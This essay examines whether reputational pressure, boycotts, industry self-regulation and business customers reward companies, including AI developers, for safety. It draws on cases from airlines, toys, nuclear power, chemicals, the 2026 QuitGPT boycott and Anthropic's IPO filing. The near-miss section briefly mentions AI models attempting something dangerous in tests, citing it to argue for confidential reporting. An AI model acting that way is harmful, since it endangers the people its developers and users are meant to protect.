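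Whether a crash also hurts rival airlines seems to depend on the size of the disaster. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large ones. The size of the rival may matter as well. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety*, a study of fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997, found that passengers didn't switch to other large airlines after a crash at a large airline, but small airlines lost passengers. Small airlines may therefore have the most to fear from a large airline's mistakes, even though they have the least influence over it.

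### The toy recalls of 2007

Toy buyers seem to have blamed the whole industry much more heavily. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a wave of toy recalls, mostly because of lead, and almost all of the toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, used a large consumer panel to follow sales of infant and preschool toys from January 2005 to December 2007. Because about half of all toy sales come at Christmas, they compared the last quarter of each year, and checked whether the types of toy a manufacturer had recalled sold worse than its other toys. Shops take recalled toys off the shelves at once, so any later change in sales shows what buyers concluded about the remaining toys.

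Manufacturers with no recalls sold about 25% fewer of these toys at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. The types of toy that a manufacturer had recalled did about 30% worse than its other types. In the journal version of the study, Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012) counted 212 recalls of toys and other children's products instead of 276, but they still found large losses for manufacturers with no recalls.

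Buyers didn't punish a manufacturer's whole range, though. Mattel had 12 recalls, but after adjusting for sales early in each year, its Christmas sales fell by 18% from 2006, less than the whole market's 25%. Tomy had no recalls but did worse than the market. Mattel sold many kinds of toys, so parents who avoided one kind could easily buy another from Mattel. Tomy depended on toy vehicles, and the most notorious recall of the year covered 1.5 million Thomas & Friends trains and accessories made by another company, RC2. RC2's sales of Thomas vehicles fell by 58.5%, and other manufacturers' fell by 42.9%. Many parents probably didn't know which company had made which train.

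The effect of a recall on sales appears to have depended on news coverage. Recalls that attracted fewer than ten news stories had no detectable effect, while those that attracted more than 100 had a large one. But all the recalls in the second group were Mattel's, so something about the company could help explain the difference.

The industry-wide fall in sales is also less certain than the differences between types of toy, because Freedman and colleagues had no group of unaffected toys for comparison, and toys go in and out of fashion. A weak economy doesn't easily explain the fall, because book sales held steady and video game sales rose. Parents may have bought fewer but more expensive toys, since spending fell by less than the number of toys sold. In October 2007, 45% of Americans told pollsters they would avoid toys from China, but the share of toys made elsewhere stayed below 5%, partly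 because there were so few to buy.

Investors distinguished more between companies. Between 22 May and the end of the year, shares in toy companies with recalls fell by 25.6%, while shares in those without fell by 7.6%. In 2008 Congress cut the legal limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 for every manufacturer, including those without recalls.

The most likely reason toys and airlines differ is that the toy recalls exposed a practice most of the industry shared. Nearly every toy company manufactured in China, so a parent who read about lead in one company's paint had good reason to wonder about the others. A crash more often looks like one airline's misfortune. AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so a failure that seems to come from training could make customers wary of all of them, while a careless leak of customer data might hurt only the company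 responsible.

### How nuclear plants came to police one another

In an extreme case, the whole US nuclear industry suffered for one utility's accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public reaction stopped the industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 oil rig disaster and studied nuclear power as a possible model for the oil industry.

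Before the accident, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself", as Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on how the industry changed. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their plants. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, they chose a retired admiral, Eugene Wilkinson, to run it because the navy's reactors had an extraordinary safety record.

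The commission described how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and whether the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor.

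INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At a dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the sites with a 1 in front of everyone.

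Embarrassment was one of several pressures INPO could put on utilities. The utilities insured their own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they owned jointly. It saw INPO's grades and charged safer plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance. INPO also met the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

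The utilities learned how much this mattered at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't do enough to satisfy them, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. The case was a strong warning to other utilities, but it took more than three years and required the regulator's power to close the plant.

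Nuclear plants clearly improved. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much less frequent, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, the commission reported. INPO's contribution is harder to judge, because every utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants. A plant that shuts down less often also sells more electricity, so its owner would have had a reason to improve anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of nuclear safety, has said that INPO was not always rigorous enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. I find the Peach Bottom case more persuasive than the industry's averages, because INPO acted there against the wishes of a paying member.

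### Why the chemical industry's program did worse

Chemical companies also had a shared reputation to repair. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Canadian companies responded with a program called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. The US industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989 because the public distrusted the industry, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that associations had imposed them only in industries the public considered dangerous or untrustworthy.

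*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly. It concluded that an industry can't easily regulate itself without explicit sanctions. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a similar result using records from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies chose whether to join, so members might have polluted more for other reasons. After correcting for this, the paper estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members' plants could have been getting cleaner while still lagging well behind the others.

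A promise to pollute less could have this effect if it reassured the public. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining a respected program, because neighbors and regulators may then leave it alone. However, both studies depend on companies' own reports to the Toxics Release Inventory. If members reported more honestly than other companies, they would look worse than they were.

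The association later changed the program. Its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), and from 2005 members had to be certified by outside auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found in preliminary results that emissions from members' plants then fell compared with those of other chemical plants. Nearly 1,200 sites now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council also reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but it gives no figures for non-members, so it is hard to tell whether the program caused the cut.

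| | INPO | Responsible Care before the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Every nuclear utility | Some chemical companies |
| Who checked | Inspectors from outside the plant | No outside check required |
| Pressure from peers | Chief executives heard every site's grade | Executives pressed laggards at industry meetings |
| Other penalties | Higher premiums, a report to the regulator, shutdown | Possible expulsion |

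Peer pressure existed in both industries, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Executives need to know which company is careless before they can put much pressure on it, and they learned this from INPO's inspections. Responsible Care seems to have worked better once it had outside checks, which is the best evidence that such checks matter. No comparable evidence separates the effects of INPO's insurer, its regulator and its small membership. King, writing in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, thinks that successful programs need both impartial checks and a threat from government or campaigners. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency.

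Who runs the program also matters. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among offshore workers was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

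The leading AI companies are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they would probably need inspectors who don't work for a rival. The nuclear utilities had little to lose by letting one another's staff inspect their plants, because they mostly served separate regions and used similar reactors. AI companies also don't appear to share an insurer that could raise their premiums for a bad grade.

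### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

INPO shares useful lessons from its inspections with every plant after removing the site's name. Aviation has a similar arrangement for individual mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

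In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such warnings from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licenses, so the reports go to NASA, which has no such power. NASA removes names and other identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter, and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database.

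The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot hadn't committed another in the previous five years.

Near misses are useful to learn from because they are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. But often only the people involved know about them, and they will keep quiet if a report could get them fired or put their employer in the news. The commission reported that 46% of the Deepwater Horizon crew members surveyed a few weeks before the rig exploded in 2010 thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

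Publishing each company's number of reports would make this worse. Suppose one airline's crews report 80 of their 100 near misses and another's report 20 of their 200. The first airline is safer and more honest, but a newspaper that ranked the two by number of reports would call it four times as dangerous. The first airline's managers would soon learn to discourage reports.

It is hard to show how many lives confidential reporting has saved. Major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, but better aircraft, training and inspection all contributed. Confidentiality can also protect a company that ought to answer to the public, so it suits near misses better than accidents. In the United States, federal investigators publish their findings on airline crashes and name the airline.

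Staff at AI companies also see near misses that outsiders don't, such as a model that attempts something dangerous in a test and fails. Other companies could learn from reports of these cases. But there are so few leading companies that removing the name from a report might not hide its source, so the people who write the reports would need firm protection from punishment as well as anonymity.

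## Do boycotts and campaigns change companies?

Boycotters usually try to make a company give up one particular practice by driving away its customers. They rarely reduce its sales by much, but they sometimes win their demands, mainly when the press covers the boycott. At least one campaign forced factories to raise wages. When OpenAI faced a boycott in early 2026, it promised within days to change a contract, but the boycott was not about its spending on safety research.

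### Bad publicity matters more than lost sales

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to a business school summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of coverage, and coverage had more effect on a company whose reputation was already falling. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference.

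The 37% probably overstates how often boycotts succeed, because it leaves out those that no national newspaper covered. In another study, described by Kellogg Insight, companies gave in to about 22% of 210 boycotts. Reporters may also prefer to cover boycotts that already look likely to win, which would make coverage seem more effective than it is.

King explains in *Do Boycotts Work?* (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research) that boycotts seldom hurt sales because shoppers keep to their habits and many boycotters were never customers. For example, an animal rights activist who boycotts KFC wasn't buying much fried chicken before. Danye Wang, an accounting professor, reached a similar conclusion from store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. Wang suggests in *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (University of Iowa)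 that stockholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company than its shoppers.

Investors seem to react to boycotts. According to the Kellogg School of Management, King looked at 133 boycotts and found that the target's shares fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.7% is $70 million, which could easily be more than the cost of conceding. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in early 2026, so boycotters couldn't hurt it in this way, though it was reportedly planning to go public.

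### Companies can change the subject

A targeted company can also publicize its good works instead of addressing the complaint. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) counted press releases in which 221 boycotted companies linked themselves to a good cause, such as disaster relief, education or the environment. It matched each company with one that was not boycotted but was similar in size, reputation and record of such announcements. The boycotted companies averaged 2.4 announcements in the six months before the boycott and 3.4 in the six months after, while the matched companies fell from 2.6 to about 2.4. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% increase in the target's announcements.

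None of the press releases mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King also found no significant change in the share of announcements that involved a donation or in the size of the donations. Total giving may still have risen because there were more announcements, but the companies chose the causes.

Companies mostly responded in ways they were used to. Those that had made no such announcements before a boycott rarely made many afterwards, however much coverage it got. Among those that had made three, heavy coverage more than doubled the chance of a strong response. The leading AI companies already announce safety work all the time, so bad press may well bring more announcements, whether or not their safety researchers get more chips. Critics call it *safetywashing* when a company presents work as a safety advance but the work mainly improves its capability or reputation.

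Good publicity before anything goes wrong can also protect a company. From 2000 to 2008 BP advertised itself with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and by the end a third of people in one survey considered it a green brand. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) compares BP gas stations with stations in areas where BP had none. In May, BP stations' prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or about 18% of a typical retail margin. Over the five months before BP sealed the well, the average fall was 1.1 cents, and sales to drivers with company fuel cards were 4.2% lower. Prices then recovered, but fuel-card sales stayed down.

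The fall in price was smaller in places where BP had advertised more, but BP may have advertised most where people already liked it. To account for this, Barrage and colleagues used election calendars. Political advertisements push other advertisements off the air, so areas with more elections had seen less of BP's campaign for reasons unrelated to BP. Using this method, they found that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the price fall by about 1.4 cents, enough to cancel the average fall. They detected no such protection for fuel card sales, which weakens the result somewhat.

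Drivers who avoided BP partly punished independent dealers, who own or lease most American gas stations. BP itself agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case. Chyn argues in *Beyond reproach* (American Economic Association, 2020) that governments can design taxes and fines to catch cases that advertising rules would miss. After an accident, an AI company with a reputation for caution might get the same benefit of the doubt that BP got, whether or not it deserved that reputation.

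### A campaign that raised wages

The best evidence that campaigners can make companies spend more comes from Indonesia. In the early 1990s, activists and reporters began to attack Nike, Reebok and Adidas over conditions in the Indonesian factories that made their goods. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wages in foreign-owned and exporting factories before and after the campaigns, and found large increases in real wages at the factories activists had targeted.

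An earlier article on the same campaigns, Harrison and Scorse's *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (2005), reports that between 1990 and 1996 real wages rose 20% to 25% more at foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and shoe factories in the targeted districts than at similar factories elsewhere. Skilled workers at the targeted factories got no such extra raise. A local economic boom would probably have raised skilled wages too, so this makes it more likely that the campaigns were responsible.

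Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment, although opponents of such campaigns warn that higher wages will put poor workers out of work. But profits and investment fell, and smaller factories became more likely to close. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), a first version of the research, reports that new jobs at the surviving factories made up for those lost in closures, though the activists had probably driven some factories out of Indonesia. The data end in 1996, just before a currency crisis, so they don't show whether the gains lasted.

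Pressure from the United States, as well as from activists, pushed up wages in Indonesia. The US was threatening to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges over labor rights, and the Indonesian government responded by steeply raising the minimum wage. This raised real manufacturing wages by about 25%. But many factories ignored the law. In 1995, fewer than 40% of domestically owned factories paid production workers an average wage above the minimum, compared with 70% of foreign-owned ones.

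The campaigns worked on companies with famous brands to protect, but workers at domestic textile and shoe factories, which American shoppers had never heard of, got smaller raises than workers in other domestic industries. An AI campaign would probably also work best on a company with a well-known chatbot and have little effect on a developer that few consumers could name.

### What AI campaigners could learn from eggs

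Some AI campaigners want to copy the people who persuaded food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The egg campaigns press one company at a time for a change that outsiders can check, such as a switch to cage-free eggs by a certain date. They often begin with friendly meetings, then turn to petitions, protests and bad publicity if the company refuses.

Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of these groups, counted about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies in ten years. Among companies whose deadline for going cage-free had passed, 88%, or almost 1,000, had kept their promise. Bollard is not a neutral judge, and the figure counts companies rather than hens, so the result would look worse if some of the largest egg buyers were among the other 12%. Even so, the rate is higher than for most voluntary promises.

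A campaigner who had left The Humane League, one of the animal groups, to try the same thing with AI companies doubted that it would be so easy. The campaigner argued that a company gives in when it expects the campaign to cost it at least as much as meeting the demand. If a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs and cage-free eggs cost 20% more, switching would cost it $2 million a year, and a moderately large campaign could do more damage than that. An AI company could lose far more, perhaps the whole market, by meeting a demand that lets a rival pull ahead.

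A supporter of the idea replied that a race also makes delays and distractions more damaging to a company, so campaigners would have more power over it too. The former Humane League campaigner found this persuasive. The argument seems right for small demands, such as publishing the results of a shared safety test. It is much less convincing for a demand to move a quarter of a company's compute into safety research, because no AI boycott has come close to threatening a loss that large.

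The campaigner also worried about vague promises. Food companies readily said they would "strive" to give animals good lives, but were much more reluctant to promise to meet a named standard, because then someone could hold them to it. AI companies would presumably prefer vague promises too, and campaigners had no agreed list of safety tests to demand. Animal groups had faced a similar problem when they wanted chickens that grew more slowly but didn't yet know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a particular certifier approved once the research was done. An AI company could likewise promise to run and publish whatever tests a named outside body chose.

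Campaigners also have to decide how to treat a company that has improved a little. *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, an online post by a former cage-free campaigner, criticizes advertisements that attacked AI companies' safety frameworks and quoted the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe. If a company gets worse press for publishing a weak framework than it got for having none, its rivals learn not to publish one. Leaders may also stop warning of catastrophe if their words are used against them. Animal groups often praised partial progress instead. When the restaurant chain Popeyes made a pledge on chicken welfare, Mercy for Animals publicly commended it, although the group surely wanted more.

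Some readers disagreed. One thought the public was entitled to know that people building AI believed it might wipe out humanity, and to be outraged that they were building it anyway. Another wanted some groups to praise more while others attacked more, because aggressive activists can make moderate ones look reasonable. The campaigner answered that this might help a cause in general but didn't help a reform that the aggressive activists were attacking. In the campaigner's experience, calling cage-free eggs a scam had only spread the myth that the change was meaningless, when evidence suggested that it cut hens' hours of suffering by nearly half. The second reader withdrew the objection.

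Campaigners are right to thank companies for real improvements, because a penalty works badly when it also falls on careful companies. But a safety framework can be so weak that it commits a company to nothing, and praising it would reward the company for an announcement. Campaigners therefore need to know what a company has changed before they decide whether to thank it.

### The QuitGPT boycott

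The QuitGPT campaign was urging people to stop using OpenAI's ChatGPT before the events of Friday 27 February 2026 made it famous, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. That Friday, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* explains. Hours after the order, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified systems.

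It wasn't clear how much the two companies differed. Ekpotu (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* that OpenAI had accepted the terms Anthropic turned down. Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* that the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to the ones Anthropic wanted. Few of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend could have known which account was right.

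Many people did delete it, to judge by estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps.

| What Sensor Tower measured | Day | Change from the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads (US) | Friday 27 February | +37% |
| Claude downloads (US) | Saturday 28 February | +51% |
| ChatGPT downloads (US) | Saturday 28 February | −13% |
| ChatGPT downloads (US) | Sunday 1 March | −5% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls (US) | Saturday 28 February | +295% |
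| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Saturday 28 February | +775% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | Sunday 1 March | +100% |

The 295% increase means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday, but the percentage doesn't show how many people that was. If 20,000 people deleted it on Friday, for example, 79,000 did on Saturday, when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users worldwide. Ekpotu's claim that OpenAI lost "millions of its loyal customers in a single weekend" because of the contract is much stronger than these figures support.

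Claude topped the US iPhone app rankings that Saturday and led on all phones by Monday. But app rankings reflect new downloads, and most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it. Claude had also been gaining users since Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements earlier in the month, so the dispute can't explain all of its growth.

The organizers' own count is even weaker evidence. By 5 March they claimed that more than 1.5 million people had pledged to delete the app, about one in every 600 weekly users, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). Nobody checked whether those people had been using ChatGPT or whether they had left. The sign-up form offered several boxes, only one for canceling a paid subscription, and the total seems to have included anyone who ticked any of them. Losing a free user may even save OpenAI money on computing, though investors don't like to see user numbers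 fall.

Even so, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reacted quickly. On 2 March he wrote that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and said that OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out using its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens.

This looks like a typical successful boycott in King's research, because the coverage was intense and OpenAI made a concession that was easy for it to make while keeping the contract. Altman maintained that the company's agreements already didn't permit domestic mass surveillance, so the amendment may only have spelled out what OpenAI intended. It also isn't certain that customers forced the change, because Altman was facing employees too and had called a company-wide meeting for the Tuesday.

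### What happened to ChatGPT and Claude afterwards

ChatGPT continued to lose market share, but it had already been losing it for a year. Its share of the US mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) had already reported that Google's Gemini was catching up.

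The most useful figures for the following months come from Statcounter, a web analytics company that counts clicks from chatbots to websites. Its *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of these clicks at 76.85% in April, down 1.3 percentage points from March and more than 7 points from a year earlier. Claude's share more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April (TechRadar, 2026), which means it kept at least four-fifths of its March gain.

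However, ChatGPT's losses in April went to Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, not to Claude, and none of those products' makers had refused a Pentagon request. By then people seem to have been leaving for ordinary reasons, such as a better product or one that came with software they already used. Clicks also don't measure users directly, because someone who asks Claude to write code may never click on a link.

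In June ChatGPT's market share fell below half on another measure, while Claude had 10.3%, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow*. Claude's monthly users had grown by 640% in a year, though much of that growth came before the boycott. ARY News lists other things that may have put people off ChatGPT, including the arrival of advertisements and OpenAI's shift towards business products. None of these figures shows how many paying subscribers or how much revenue OpenAI lost over the Pentagon deal. The Algorithmic Bridge calculated that even a loss of 10 million weekly users would be about 1% of the total.

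Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. To replace that revenue, it would need more than 800,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Its case was partly about safety in the ordinary sense, since Amodei argued that current systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, agreed that they were unreliable but said Anthropic's hype had helped persuade the military to use them.

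QuitGPT shows that some consumers will switch chatbots over a company's conduct, at least when two companies appear to make opposite choices on the same day and the alternative is free and about as good. Companies rarely make such clearly opposed choices about safety research. The dispute was about weapons and surveillance, so it didn't show people who moved to Claude which company spent more on making its models safe. OpenAI changed a contract term, but there is no public sign that it changed its safety budget. If boycotters had demanded a bigger safety budget, they would have had no published figures to check whether OpenAI had complied.

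## Do business customers and investors reward AI companies for safety?

A large business customer has much more power over an AI company than someone who deletes an app. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), which is roughly $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic would have needed about 9 million people paying $20 a month over those nine months to replace the revenue from one such customer.

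Businesses want some kinds of safety, and Anthropic has long argued that a reputation for safety wins business customers, because a company that gives an AI model access to its files and computers wants a supplier it can trust. But the quality of the code Claude writes explains Anthropic's sales better than the company's reputation does, and there is little sign that the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 paid extra for safety.

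### Why companies bought Claude

OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, and it was still ahead of Anthropic in early 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset* (2026), which attributes Anthropic's lead to the popularity of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

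Anthropic was already known for safety in 2023 and 2024, when it sold far less, so its reputation can't explain the sudden jump in sales as easily as a much better product can. Most of the growth seems to have come from customers who were already using Claude. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend at two different times, at about 900%. If Anthropic measures this over a year, as companies usually do, its existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. A good reputation might persuade a company to try Claude, but few companies would multiply their spending by nine unless the product was useful.

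Reputation could still matter in a way that sales figures don't show. A bank might rule out any AI supplier it distrusts, then choose the remaining supplier whose model codes best. Anthropic would need its reputation to make that sale, even though the bank would base its final choice on coding ability.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, attributes this mainly to Anthropic's models becoming less impressive relative to OpenAI's. That explanation is consistent with buyers caring most about quality. But both companies had also reported security incidents involving their AI agents that summer, so some buyers may have hesitated because of safety.

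A survey could separate these motives by asking companies how much more they would pay for a model that is less likely to harm strangers, but no public survey appears to have done so. Asking only whether safety matters would not be enough, because a manager who ticks "safety" as a reason for choosing a supplier may mean only that the model rarely makes mistakes and keeps client records private. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* says that reliability and security are under intense scrutiny in this market, and both protect the buyer.

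Safety measures that protect other people can even put customers off. Mowshowitz mentions that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models, had problems over data retention, meaning how long a supplier keeps its customers' data. Records of how people use a model can help its developer catch misuse, but a law firm may not want the developer to keep any.

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons also mainly protected people who weren't its customers. The company has since warned investors that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so any lost sales were small compared with the growth. Some consumers seem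 to have chosen Claude because of the refusal, but it is unknown whether any businesses did.

AI companies sometimes have to turn away paying customers to protect other people. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this came from distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. Anthropic has a selfish reason to stop distillation, since it helps competitors. Cutting off customers whose misuse harmed other people but not the company would be a bigger sacrifice for safety.

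### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The cover presents safety as part of the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

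In the risk section, by contrast, Anthropic describes safety largely as something that could cost it money. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces many of the passages. Anthropic warns that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could badly damage its business, even if the company isn't at fault. This warning is consistent with its claim about customers, since a company that competes on trust has more to lose when people stop trusting it.

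Anthropic tells investors that its support for regulation could also hurt its business, because the rules it favors could restrict its products and slow its growth relative to competitors. It warns that its public positions could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

Anthropic says regulators have used what it publishes to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than they apply to "less transparent competitors". If so, a company can be worse off for publishing its safety problems than for hiding them, which discourages rivals from publishing theirs. Requiring every company to publish the same information would remove much of that disadvantage.

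Anthropic also says that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. That supports the earlier argument that lawsuits work badly for the largest risks.

According to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The company offers to let outside evaluators work on the inside, but it wants any limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Rijo reports that an amendment on 2 November added that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet a definition in Anthropic's own safety framework.

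An investor who read all this would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to sacrifice growth for safety while its competitors kept going. In the race described earlier, Anthropic prefers everyone to be careful but goes fast as long as its rivals do.

### Did the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. The wording is certainly mild. Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believed that estimate and wanted investors to understand it would probably have used stronger wording.

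Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing's risk section covers harm to other people only when that harm could become a cost to Anthropic. The section takes up about 30% of the filing, but it mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

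That description of the filing is fair, but the law is more at fault than Anthropic, because a prospectus is meant to tell investors about the risks to them. The filing's omissions show how much harm to others a company can leave out of its calculations while giving investors nearly 70,000 words of warnings.

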